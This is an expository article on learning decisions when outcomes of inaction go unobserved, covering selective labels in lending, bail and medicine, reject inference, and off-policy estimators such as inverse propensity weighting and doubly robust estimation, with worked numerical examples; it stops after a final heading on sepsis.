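# Learning when not to act when the outcome of the other choice is never seen

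## What stays unknown when a system holds back

A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The refusal may have prevented a default or turned away a good customer, and the bank's records look the same in both cases. The same gap appears wherever a person or a program decides whether to act or hold back and can see the result of only one of the two choices. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied how to learn good decisions from such records. This is hardest when holding back is usually right, because a decision-maker that seldom acts collects little evidence about what happens when it does.

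The missing outcomes can be numerous. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, an analysis of more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase mortgages from 2018 to 2024, found that tighter monetary policy in 2022 and 2023 raised the share of applications that lenders denied from 12.2% to 15.7%. At the higher rate, lenders get no repayment history from nearly one application in six.

### One case, two potential outcomes

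In the standard formulation, every case has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen if the decision-maker acted, and Y(0) is what would happen if it did not. Both are defined whatever the decision. If the action is lending, Y(1) is whether the applicant would repay the loan. An applicant whom the bank refuses still has a Y(1), but the bank never sees it.

Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the decision on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He argued that confidence about the unseen outcome rests on an assumption, even when someone flicks a switch, sees the lamp come on and feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That person would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering on and off by itself a minute earlier. Nobody can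 be as confident about how a child who spent a year on a new arithmetic course would have done on the old one, since the child can't repeat the same year.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can compare measurements across time by assuming stability, for instance that an instrument would give the same reading today as it did last week. A statistician can estimate the average effect instead of each individual's. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), so the two averages can come from different people. This works only if each group resembles the whole population. A bank's borrowers do not resemble the applicants it refused, because the bank chose people who looked likely to repay.

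### The value of holding back

The *value of inaction* is the expected payoff of not acting, given a case's recorded features. A system should act only if the expected payoff of acting, given the same features, is higher.

Take a lender that gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 50 when a borrower defaults. Refusing brings in nothing and costs nothing, so the value of inaction is 0. If p is the chance that a certain kind of applicant defaults, the expected payoff of lending is

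10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p,

which is above zero only when p is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. Applicants with a 10% chance of default bring in 4 each on average. Those with a 20% chance lose the lender 2 each, even though four in five of them would repay. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, works out the general form of this calculation and notes the same oddity, that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true.

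The cutoff falls as the value of holding back rises. If a repaid loan gains g, a default loses l and holding back is worth v, the lender should lend only when the probability of default p is below (g − v)/(g + l). In the example, if the lender could earn a safe 4 by putting the money elsewhere, the cutoff would drop from 1/6 to 1/10.

These numbers are invented but not far from real ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) includes a case study of a lender that profits only when at least 82% of a group of borrowers avoid default, the rate that goes with a common cutoff of 620 on the US FICO credit score. For that lender, a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good applicant. The German credit data, a set of loan records that researchers have long used for practice, comes with a ratio of five to one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive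 learning*, a tutorial for the widely used software library scikit-learn, still uses that ratio.

Elkan found a mistake in how the costs supplied with those German records treat refusals. The table sets a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 otherwise. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two refusal costs must be equal. To show the error, Elkan compares two banks. One accepts a good customer and a bad one, refuses another of each, and ends up 4 down. The other lends to four customers who all repay, and ends up 4 ahead. The difference is 8, but the table puts it at 6. The mistake leaves the cutoff at 1/6, because it adds the same amount to both choices for every good applicant, but it distorts any comparison between pools of applicants.

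The arithmetic is easy once the lender knows p, but the lender has to estimate p from the people it lent to. If it underestimates a group's risk, it lends to them and can correct the estimate when more of them default than it expected. But if it overestimates the risk and refuses the whole group, it never sees whether they would have repaid, so it has no data to correct the estimate.

### Acting is not the same as revealing

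The lender in the example learns the outcome by acting, but in some other settings a decision-maker learns it by holding back. A judge who acts by detaining a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court and avoided a new arrest if released, which is what the judge was trying to predict. A bank that acts by blocking a card payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

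A *revealing decision*, such as granting a loan or releasing a defendant, lets the decision-maker observe the outcome of interest. A *hiding decision*, such as refusing the loan or detaining the defendant, prevents the decision-maker from observing it. Data have *selective labels* when outcomes are recorded only for cases that received the revealing decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples in laboratory testing, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery in intensive care, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. For uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened.

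A phone that prompts its owner to take a walk can count steps whether or not it sends a prompt. But it records only the outcome of the decision it made, so the count after a prompt does not show how far the same person would have walked without one.

The potential outcome a decision-maker needs to predict depends on the decision's purpose. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates "selective opportunity" from "selective intervention". In the first, a bank or bail judge grants an opportunity and wants to know the risk if the person receives it. In the second, a school offers tutoring and wants to know who would fail without it. Students who passed because of tutoring appear in the school's records as passes, so a model trained on those records will rate similar students as safe. The paper cites earlier work that found this error, with risk understated most for high-risk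 people who would respond best to help.

Which option to call "acting" is partly a convention. If the judge's action is release instead of detention, Y(1) and Y(0) swap in the notation, but a defendant's behavior after release can still be observed only if the judge releases them.

### What inaction pays, and to whom

A lender knows in advance that refusing a loan has a payoff of zero, so the lender only has to estimate the payoff of lending. A doctor deciding whether to test a patient has a harder problem. A patient sent home without the test may be well, or may die of a condition it would have caught, so the doctor has to estimate the value of not testing as well as the value of testing.

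Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use two parables in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* to distinguish prediction from intervention. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Anyone who later learns whether it rained can work out how either choice would have turned out. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more, because the patient's health depends on the prescription in a way that nobody knows beforehand. A refused loan falls between the two, because the lender can work out the result of refusing any applicant but learns the result of lending only for those who borrow.

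Sometimes the decision that hides the outcome has an uncertain payoff. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should block a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 3.8%, but should let a $50 payment through until the chance reaches about 23%. Most of the $1,000 payments it blocks near the 3.8% cutoff will be legitimate, and the bank may never learn which ones.

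A lender that knows its own payoff still doesn't know what a rejected applicant loses. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made small loans, mostly for four months at an annual rate of 200%. A computer program randomly picked some rejected applicants for approval, but loan officers complied in only 53% of these cases. Even so, six to twelve months later, the applicants it had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work than rejected applicants it had not picked, and 5.8 points less likely to report recent household hunger. They also reported somewhat more stress, though that difference could be due to chance. A lender's accounts would not record these outcomes, so the researchers had to hire an independent survey firm to measure them.

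Borrowers in the experiment repaid 71.5% of these second-look loans in full, against 76.4% of ordinary first loans. That is a much higher failure rate than one in six, but Karlan and Zinman estimate that the loans still made a profit of about $32 each because of the high interest rates. They call the size of the profit speculative because it depends on assumptions about staff costs. If the estimate is roughly right, the company was refusing people it should have accepted, even though it had correctly entered the payoff for refusal as zero.

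### Old rules, new rules and the records between them

People who want to improve a decision rule usually start with records of decisions made by another rule, human or automatic, called the *logging policy*. In the US mortgage data, one threshold in this policy is visible. According to *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points when an applicant's monthly debt payments reach 50% of income. Logging policies also vary from lender to lender, so records pooled from many lenders mix many policies. The St. Louis Fed's *The Mortgage Borrower Who Can’t Fail and the One Who Can’t Win* reports that borrowers' finances alone explain about 10% of the variation in decisions, and that adding the lender's identity raises this to over 30%.

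The *target policy* is the new rule whose value someone wants to estimate, ideally before using it. An example is lending to everyone whose predicted chance of default is below 1/6.

What the old records can tell about the new rule depends first on the *propensity*, the probability that the logging policy takes a given decision in a given case. Nobody writes this number down when a loan officer decides by judgment, so analysts have to estimate it from how often similar applicants got loans. Karlan and Zinman knew part of it exactly, because their software set it. Among the 787 rejected applicants whom officers considered borderline, those with better credit scores had a 0.50 chance of the message to approve and those with worse scores had a 0.25 chance. (These are the propensities of the message. The chance of an actual loan was lower, since officers could ignore the computer.)

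Another 705 applicants, whom officers judged plainly unfit for credit, had no chance of a loan. A target policy that lent to them would violate *overlap*, the condition that the logging policy had some chance of making each decision the target policy would make in similar cases. There would be no repayment records for those 705 people, and a larger experiment with the same rule would not have produced any. Liu and colleagues state a stricter version, in which both decisions must have at least a fixed minimum probability for every kind of person.

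Even when overlap holds, the records can mislead if there is an *unobserved confounder*, a factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome but is absent from the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who considers a defendant's demeanour. Guerdan and colleagues mention what social workers hear over the phone when deciding whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment.

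For the 10/50 lender, this can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on file. A loan officer meets them all and lends to the 60 who seem reliable, 6 of whom default. If the officer had also lent to the other 40, 12 of them would have defaulted. The recorded default rate is 10%, well below the cutoff, which suggests that a new rule lending to all such applicants would earn 4 per loan. The true rate across all 100 is 18%, so the new rule would lose 0.8 per loan. The overlap condition does not reveal the problem, because every applicant has the same estimated propensity, 0.6. To detect the error, the lender would need the default rate among the 40 refused applicants, which it does not have.

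## How past decisions select which outcomes are known

The 40 refused applicants are absent from the lender's default rate because a loan officer judged them unreliable. Machine-learning researchers now call data of this kind "selective labels", a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is bail, where defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of those who came before the judge.

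Write D = 1 when a case received the revealing decision and D = 0 when it received the hiding one. Let Y* be the potential outcome under the revealing decision, for instance whether the defendant would miss court if released. The recorded outcome Y is then

Y = Y* if D = 1, and unobserved if D = 0.

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) uses this form. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses Y = D × Y* instead. The product is more compact, but it sets Y to zero in every hidden case, and an analyst who loses track of D will read those zeros as defendants who came to court.

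D often depends on more than one party. A judge may set bail that the defendant can't pay, and a bank may approve a loan that the applicant then turns down. The outcome stays unknown in both cases, so an analyst who models only the judge or the bank will misdescribe how the data arose.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. For example, an untested patient either has an infection or does not, and a later test could still show which. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the label Y* describes only what would have happened if the loan had been granted.

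Other fields studied this problem earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies predicting heart attacks from heart tracings, links it to what medical statisticians call *verification bias* and cites work on that bias from 1983. Economists call it sample selection, and James Heckman developed models of it in the 1970s.

### Missing at random, and other lookalikes

Missing outcomes are much easier to handle if the decision depended only on things the analyst can also see. Statisticians say that outcomes are *missing at random* when

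P(D = 1 | X, Y*) = P(D = 1 | X),

where X stands for the recorded features. Despite the name, nobody has to decide at random. A bank that lends strictly by a computed score meets the condition, because two applicants with the same features get the same decision whether or not they would repay. The default rate among accepted applicants with given features is then also the right rate for refused applicants with those features.

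Such a bank fails the overlap condition because nobody on the wrong side of its cutoff gets a loan, so no refused applicant has the same features as an accepted one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both overlap and missingness at random to get a single answer from the data. Human decision-makers tend to satisfy overlap, because they disagree enough that similar applicants get different decisions, but violate missingness at random, because they also respond to things that are not in the file.

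Private information can also affect an automated lender's data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, mention staff who override the score to refuse applicants with a county court judgment against them, and privacy rules that remove a feature an older scoring model used. They add that a lender can hardly tell from its own data whether outcomes are missing at random, because the data lack the factors that would show this.

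Selective labels are also easy to confuse with label noise, in which some recorded labels are wrong. Under selective labels, some labels are missing, but every recorded one may be right. Filling in the missing labels with "healthy" or "repaid" introduces noise that many remedies fail to correct. Group peer loss, for example, assumes that among people in the same demographic group with the same true condition, the error rate does not depend on their other features. That assumption fails when doctors choose whom to test by symptoms, because a sick patient's chance of being wrongly labeled healthy then depends on those symptoms.

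Selective labels arise even when the population of applicants stays the same, unlike a population shift, which happens when, for example, a lender expands into a new country and meets new kinds of applicants. If outcomes are missing at random, an analyst can treat the difference between accepted and refused applicants like a population shift and give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. This does not work when past decisions relied on private information, because accepted and refused applicants with identical files then have different default rates.

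### When judges see more than the file

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes a judge who meets a defendant and suspects that the defendant is more likely to flee than the recorded facts suggest. Suppose judges are good at spotting this. The figures below are invented and cover 100 defendants with short criminal records and 100 with long ones.

| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
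| Would miss court if released | 10 | 40 |
| Detained, and would have missed court | 5 | 36 |
| Detained, but would have come | 0 | 4 |
| Released | 95 | 60 |
| Released, and missed court | 5 | 4 |
| Rate among released defendants | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| True rate | 10% | 40% |

In a model trained on the released defendants, a long record would barely affect predicted risk. If the court used this model to release everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it would release all 200 people. The model would predict about 12 missed appearances, but there would be 50. The judges, using what they saw in the courtroom, had 9 missed appearances among the people they released.

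Ordinary testing would not catch this. Developers usually check a model on cases they kept out of its training, but here those cases would also be released defendants, who miss court at the rates the model predicts. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

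The distortion gets worse as judges become more skilled. If they had detained exactly the 50 people who would have missed court, every released defendant would have appeared, and the model would have learned that releasing anyone is safe. If their hunches had been worthless, the released defendants would have been a fair sample of people with the same records, and the model would have been right.

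*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) adds an unseen factor that affects both the judge's decision and the outcome, then checks how much the risk estimates change. Rambachan and colleagues similarly assume a limit on how much hidden and observed cases can differ, and report a range. Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid estimating the missing outcomes by using contraction, a method that relies on differences between judges. Many practitioners have instead tried to fill them in.

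### Reject inference

Lenders use *reject inference* to estimate whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted. The crudest version marks every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones and marks those above a chosen risk as defaulters. Parceling groups refused applicants by score and randomly marks some in each group as defaulters. The lender can set the default rate in each group higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

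*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes self-learning, which labels refused applicants in rounds. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to score the refused ones. It then adds the refused applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data, treating those predictions as real outcomes, and starts again. A wrong label from one round helps train the model that assigns labels in the next, so mistakes spread. The model is also least reliable for the people who differ most from past borrowers.

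The 2024 paper by Kozodoi and colleagues refines the procedure to limit this damage:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares refused applicants with accepted ones. The lender drops the least similar, whose labels would be guesswork, and the most similar, who would add little.
2. A simple statistical model labels the refused applicants about whom it is most confident. It adds more defaulters than repayers, since refused applicants are riskier on the whole.
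3. The lender trains a more powerful model on the enlarged data and uses that one for lending decisions.
4. The rounds stop when the estimated performance of the powerful model no longer improves.

The test used data that most researchers lack. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, supplied records of 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. In this random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of borrowers approved in the usual way.

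Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two default rates are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, so marking all of them as defaulters mislabels 16% to 27% of them. That method did worst of all, with an AUC of 0.668. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, and guessing scores 0.5. A model that ignored refused applicants scored 0.798, and the refined self-learning scored 0.817. The refined self-learning also reduced the share of bad loans among the applicants a lender would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Only four of the nine methods tested ranked applicants better overall than ignoring the refused ones.

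They gained more from changing how they evaluated models. Their procedure takes each refused applicant's estimated chance of default, for instance from the old scoring model, and draws a random label with that probability. It then measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. Evaluation on accepted borrowers alone typically misjudged a model's true AUC by 0.123, and this procedure cut the error to 0.011. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues had already ranked models by their performance on accepted borrowers and again on an unbiased sample, and found a correlation of only 0.013 between the two rankings. A lender choosing its model in the usual way, by performance on accepted borrowers, would therefore have done little better than choosing at random.

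The 2024 paper estimates that, on an average loan of $375, inferring labels adds $2.97 in profit and better evaluation adds $29.27, or about 8% of the loan, assuming the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes. Evaluation matters more in this calculation because the lender uses it to decide how many applicants to accept, and performance on past borrowers makes lending look safer than it is. The exact amount is doubtful because the paper elsewhere puts the largest gain from evaluation at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. Better evaluation adds more profit than inferred labels on either figure.

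These methods work best when outcomes are missing at random, or nearly so, and Monedo's automated approvals probably came close to that. But if staff refuse everyone with a county court judgment and the model has no record of judgments, it will predict that those people default at the same rate as borrowers without one. A Heckman model estimates the decision and the outcome together and allows the unrecorded causes of each to be correlated. In simulations where staff overrode the scores for reasons missing from the data, it did better than self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions, but it did poorly when decisions were mostly automated.

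Reject inference would not correct the bail model. It would give each of the 40 detained defendants with long records a risk of about 6.7%, and most methods would label them safe, even though 36 of them would have missed court.

### Treating agreement among experts as a label

A decision that hides an outcome is still evidence about that outcome if the person who made it had good judgment. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) use this evidence for cases that almost every expert would decide the same way, which are also the cases where overlap fails. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because decisions, unlike outcomes, are always recorded. If the predicted chance of the decision that reveals the outcome is below a small threshold, they label the case with the outcome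 that the experts' decision implies. For the remaining cases they use observed outcomes, and can weight each one by the inverse of its chance of being observed.

The researchers tested the method on records of 83,311 referrals, involving 47,305 children, to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. They used only the first referral for each child. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether an investigated child was placed outside the home within two years. With a threshold of 5%, the added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model made confident predictions for only a few of the calls that workers had screened out. The labels helped a great deal in a partly simulated version of the data, but the researchers had built its outcomes to fit the method's assumption that every confident decision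 not to investigate is correct.

Experts can agree for reasons other than a shared prediction. A judge who detains someone because the law requires it has made no prediction about that person. New Hampshire law, for example, may bar release after an arrest for murder. De-Arteaga and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the method could supply labels for defendants who are ineligible for bail, since every judge would detain them. Experts can also share a prejudice, a risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for future work. Research cited in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* found that doctors test women too little for cardiovascular disease. If doctors consistently failed to test women with certain symptoms, the method would record those women as healthy.

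*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* partly avoids this problem by using experts' guesses, so nobody has to infer a prediction from a decision.

In the bail example expert consistency has nothing to work with. Judges detained 40% of defendants with long records, which is nowhere near agreement.

### Pseudo-labels for people nobody tested

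*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* addresses hospital data in which untested patients count as healthy and doctors test some groups more readily than others. A model trained on such data will underestimate the risk of the groups that doctors test less. To correct this, the paper adapts *expectation-maximization*, a general technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to those estimates.

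It starts with one model of illness, trained on tested patients, and another that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test. In the guessing step, tested patients keep their results and each untested patient receives a *pseudo-label*, which is the estimated probability of illness. The refitting step then trains the illness model on everyone. For an untested patient with pseudo-label q and chance of testing t, it looks for the risk r that minimizes

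−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r) − q log(1 − rt).

The first two terms move r toward q. The last term lowers r, and lowers it more when t is larger. For a patient with q = 0.4, r stays at 0.4 if doctors never test such patients. If doctors almost always test them, the best r in this round is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Patients from an undertested group have a lower t, so the method reduces their estimated risk by less, which offsets some of the bias.

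In one simulated setting, doctors tested a quarter of the population and tested one group twice as often as the other, although that group was half as likely to be ill. The new method reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on the tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but its results were less steady across simulated patterns of illness. Its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

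The researchers also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of them had received the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented rules about who was tested. The method scored 0.620 in one such setting. A model with access to every label scored only 0.633, so no method was likely to score well on this task.

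The method assumes that the recorded features contain everything that links the decision to test with the illness. A doctor breaks this assumption by ordering a test because a patient looks unwell in a way the chart does not capture. The judges in the bail example break it too. The guessing step would give each detained defendant with a long record a 6.7% risk of missing court, and refitting would tend to lower that estimate, although the true figure for those 40 people is 90%. The method also gives no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

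### When each model chooses the next one's data

Lenders retrain their models as repayments come in, so each model's approvals determine which outcomes the next model can learn from. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of this with an unchanging population and outcomes missing at random. The model kept improving as its data grew, but it never caught up with one that also had data on how refused applicants would have repaid. On average, the share of its approved loans that went bad was about 6 percentage points higher. When it was evaluated only on accepted applicants, its bad-loan rate appeared to be 1.4%, but the true rate was about 21%.

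Retraining can also fail much more badly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that change the population they predict, as when a loan decision alters the applicant's later credit score. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining settles on a model that is best for the population that model produces, provided the population reacts mildly enough and everyone's outcome is visible. The paper shows that this result can fail when the lender sees only accepted applicants' outcomes, even if the population doesn't react at all.

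In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of a type coded −1, and the rest are coded +1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't go below zero. It accepts an applicant if θ times the code is at least zero, and it treats a higher product as a higher chance of repayment. If all outcomes were visible, the best choice would be θ = 0, which accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with θ slightly above zero, it accepts only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining on them raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the new model gives the −1 applicants a 5% chance of repaying. The lender keeps refusing nine-tenths of the population, all of whom would have repaid, and retraining never corrects the error because the new data includes only +1 applicants.

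The example is contrived, because a model with one adjustable number cannot rate both types as safe. The bail model made the opposite mistake and released too many people. A court that followed it would soon see 50 of them miss their court dates and could retrain the model on those cases, but only after the harm was done.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case in that range. To narrow the range, they assume the probability changes only gradually as features change. Suppose accepted applicants near the cutoff repay 60% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance. A refused applicant one unit away must have a repayment probability between 45% and 75%. At four units, the range is 0 to 100%, so the assumption no longer narrows it.

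In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the average width of these ranges fell to about 8 percentage points, and the resulting model came closer than any rival to one trained with every outcome visible. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. The worst-case method is also mathematically guaranteed to keep the model within a certain distance of the ideal one, but not to make it reach that ideal or even stop changing.

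The guarantee depends on knowing how fast repayment can change with an applicant's features, and a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn that from the people it accepts. Most of the experiments assume the right value. In one, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random.

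## Estimating the value of inaction from recorded decisions

Hospitals want to know how a new treatment rule would perform before they try it on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of such a rule, called the target policy, from records of decisions made under a different rule, called the logging policy. The simplest target policy is "do not act". A lender knows that this policy is worth zero, but a doctor has to estimate its value, which is the average of Y(0), the outcome each patient would have without treatment. The records show Y(0) only for patients whom doctors left untreated.

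An invented hospital has 1,000 patients. Of these, 800 are mild cases, and doctors leave 20% of them untreated. The records therefore include outcomes for 160 untreated mild patients, 8 of whom did badly. The other 200 patients are severe cases, and doctors leave only 1% of them, or two people, untreated. The estimated rate of bad outcomes under "never treat" is 4% if neither of the two did badly and 14% if one did.

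### Three estimators

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares the three standard ways to make such an estimate. In the formulas below, n is the number of patients, x is a patient's recorded features, and Y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise.

The first method is a fitted outcome model. The analyst trains a model m(x) on the untreated patients to predict the chance of a bad outcome without treatment, applies it to everyone and takes the average:

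estimate = (1/n) × sum of m(x) over all patients.

The simplest model here uses the observed rate in each group, which is 8/160, or 5%, for mild patients and either 0% or 50% for severe ones. The estimate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0% = 4%, or 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. This method is right if the model is right for everyone, including the kinds of patients that are rare in its data. Of the 162 untreated patients, 160 are mild, so a model that left out severity would predict about 5% or 6% for the whole hospital.

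Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of outcomes. It uses e(x), the propensity of no treatment, and counts each untreated patient 1/e(x) times, so that this patient also stands in for similar patients who got treatment:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of Y/e(x) over untreated patients.

An untreated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and an untreated severe patient 1/0.01 = 100. The eight mild patients who did badly therefore count as 40, and one severe patient who did badly would add 100. Dividing by 1,000 again gives 4% without that severe patient and 14% with them. This method is right on average if the propensities are right and none is zero.

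The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction for everyone, then uses the weights to correct the model's errors on the patients whose outcomes are known:

estimate = (1/n) × [sum of m(x) over all patients + sum of (Y − m(x))/e(x) over untreated patients].

The method works if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. If the outcome model is right, the errors Y − m(x) average out to zero within each kind of patient, however they are weighted. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors add up on average to the model's total error across all 1,000 patients, so the correction cancels it.

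In the hospital example, suppose that half of all severe patients would do badly without treatment, which makes the true answer 14%, and that one of the two untreated severe patients did badly. Suppose also that a faulty outcome model predicts that 10% of severe patients would do badly without treatment, and that a faulty propensity model estimates that severe patients have a 4% chance of going untreated.

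| | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Outcome model wrong | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| Propensities wrong | 14% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 6.5% | 8% |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the outcome model's error and the propensity error. The propensity error is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. For severe patients, the outcome model's error is −0.4 and the propensity error is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75, so the product is −0.3. Since severe patients are a fifth of the total, the estimate is 6 points too low, as in the last row.

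They also tested the three methods on nine standard classification data sets. For each item, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. The propensities were known exactly, so weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The outcome model alone was badly biased because it was too simple for the data.

Doctors' propensities are not known exactly, and all three methods also assume no unobserved confounder. That assumption is doubtful for the two untreated severe patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, except when a family decides to end extraordinary measures. If that happened here, the two patients may already have been close to death, and their outcomes exaggerate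 the danger of not treating. Their outcomes understate that danger if a doctor left them untreated because they looked better than their charts suggested.

### Two patients with a weight of 100 each

Even with perfect propensities and no confounder, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If half of severe patients would do badly without treatment, then across many reruns of the same year at a hospital, the weighted estimate would typically miss the true 14% by about 10 percentage points. In about 13% of the reruns, doctors would treat every severe patient.

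Dudík and colleagues derive variance formulas that show where this error comes from. One part of the variance grows with (1 − e)/e, which is 4 for mild patients and 99 for severe ones. A perfect outcome model would remove that part, and the doubly robust estimate would then miss by about 7 points instead of 10. The remaining error comes almost entirely from chance in whether a particular severe patient does badly, which no model can predict and which the weight of 100 magnifies.

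*Effective sample size* measures how much information is left after weighting. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 160 mild patients have a total weight of 800 and the two severe ones 200, so the effective sample size is

1,000² / (160 × 5² + 2 × 100²) = 1,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 42.

Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 162 were untreated, but by the formula the estimate is only about as reliable as one from 42 equally weighted patients. Even that figure is too high, because the formula does not account for the fact that the patients with the largest weights also have the least predictable outcomes. An ordinary sample of 42 would miss by about 5 points, half the actual error.

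Doctors rarely choose inaction for severe patients because they think it is dangerous. The better doctors are at recognizing who needs treatment, the fewer records there are of what happens to such patients without it. Collecting more data of the same kind helps slowly. The hospital would need records of about 50,000 patients to include 100 severe patients who went untreated.

### When doctors treat every severe patient

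Suppose the hospital now adopts a rule of treating all 200 severe patients. The logging policy is then deterministic for these patients, so their propensity of no treatment is zero and overlap fails.

The weighted estimate now contains only mild patients and comes to 40/1,000, or 4%, which would be right if no severe patient needed treatment. Many analysts divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients to make the estimate more stable. The result is then 40/800, or 5%, as if severe patients would do just as well without treatment as mild ones. The doubly robust estimate has no outcomes for untreated severe patients with which to correct the outcome model, so it uses the model's predictions for them unchanged. With the faulty model above, the estimate is 6%. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) shows more generally that, without overlap, the bias of weighting depends on how often the target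 policy makes decisions that the logging policy never made, and the bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the outcome model's error for those decisions.

The true answer could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. A million more patients under the same rule would not narrow that range, but assumptions about how smoothly risk varies between similar patients might narrow it.

Some medical records contain no cases of inaction. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews attempts to guide the use of heart pumps with simulators and learned policies. It found three studies that built such tools. Each included only patients who already had a pump, so none can estimate what would have happened to those patients without one.

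A simulator can run any policy, including one of no treatment. In *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, a policy of no medication scored −17.81 on average, compared with −13.72 for a policy that imitates clinicians. That order is plausible, but a simulator built from patient records is itself a fitted outcome model, so it has the same weakness where the records contain few untreated patients. Li and colleagues add that a simulator can't independently confirm the value of a policy that researchers optimized against it.

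### How "never treat" came out ahead in sepsis

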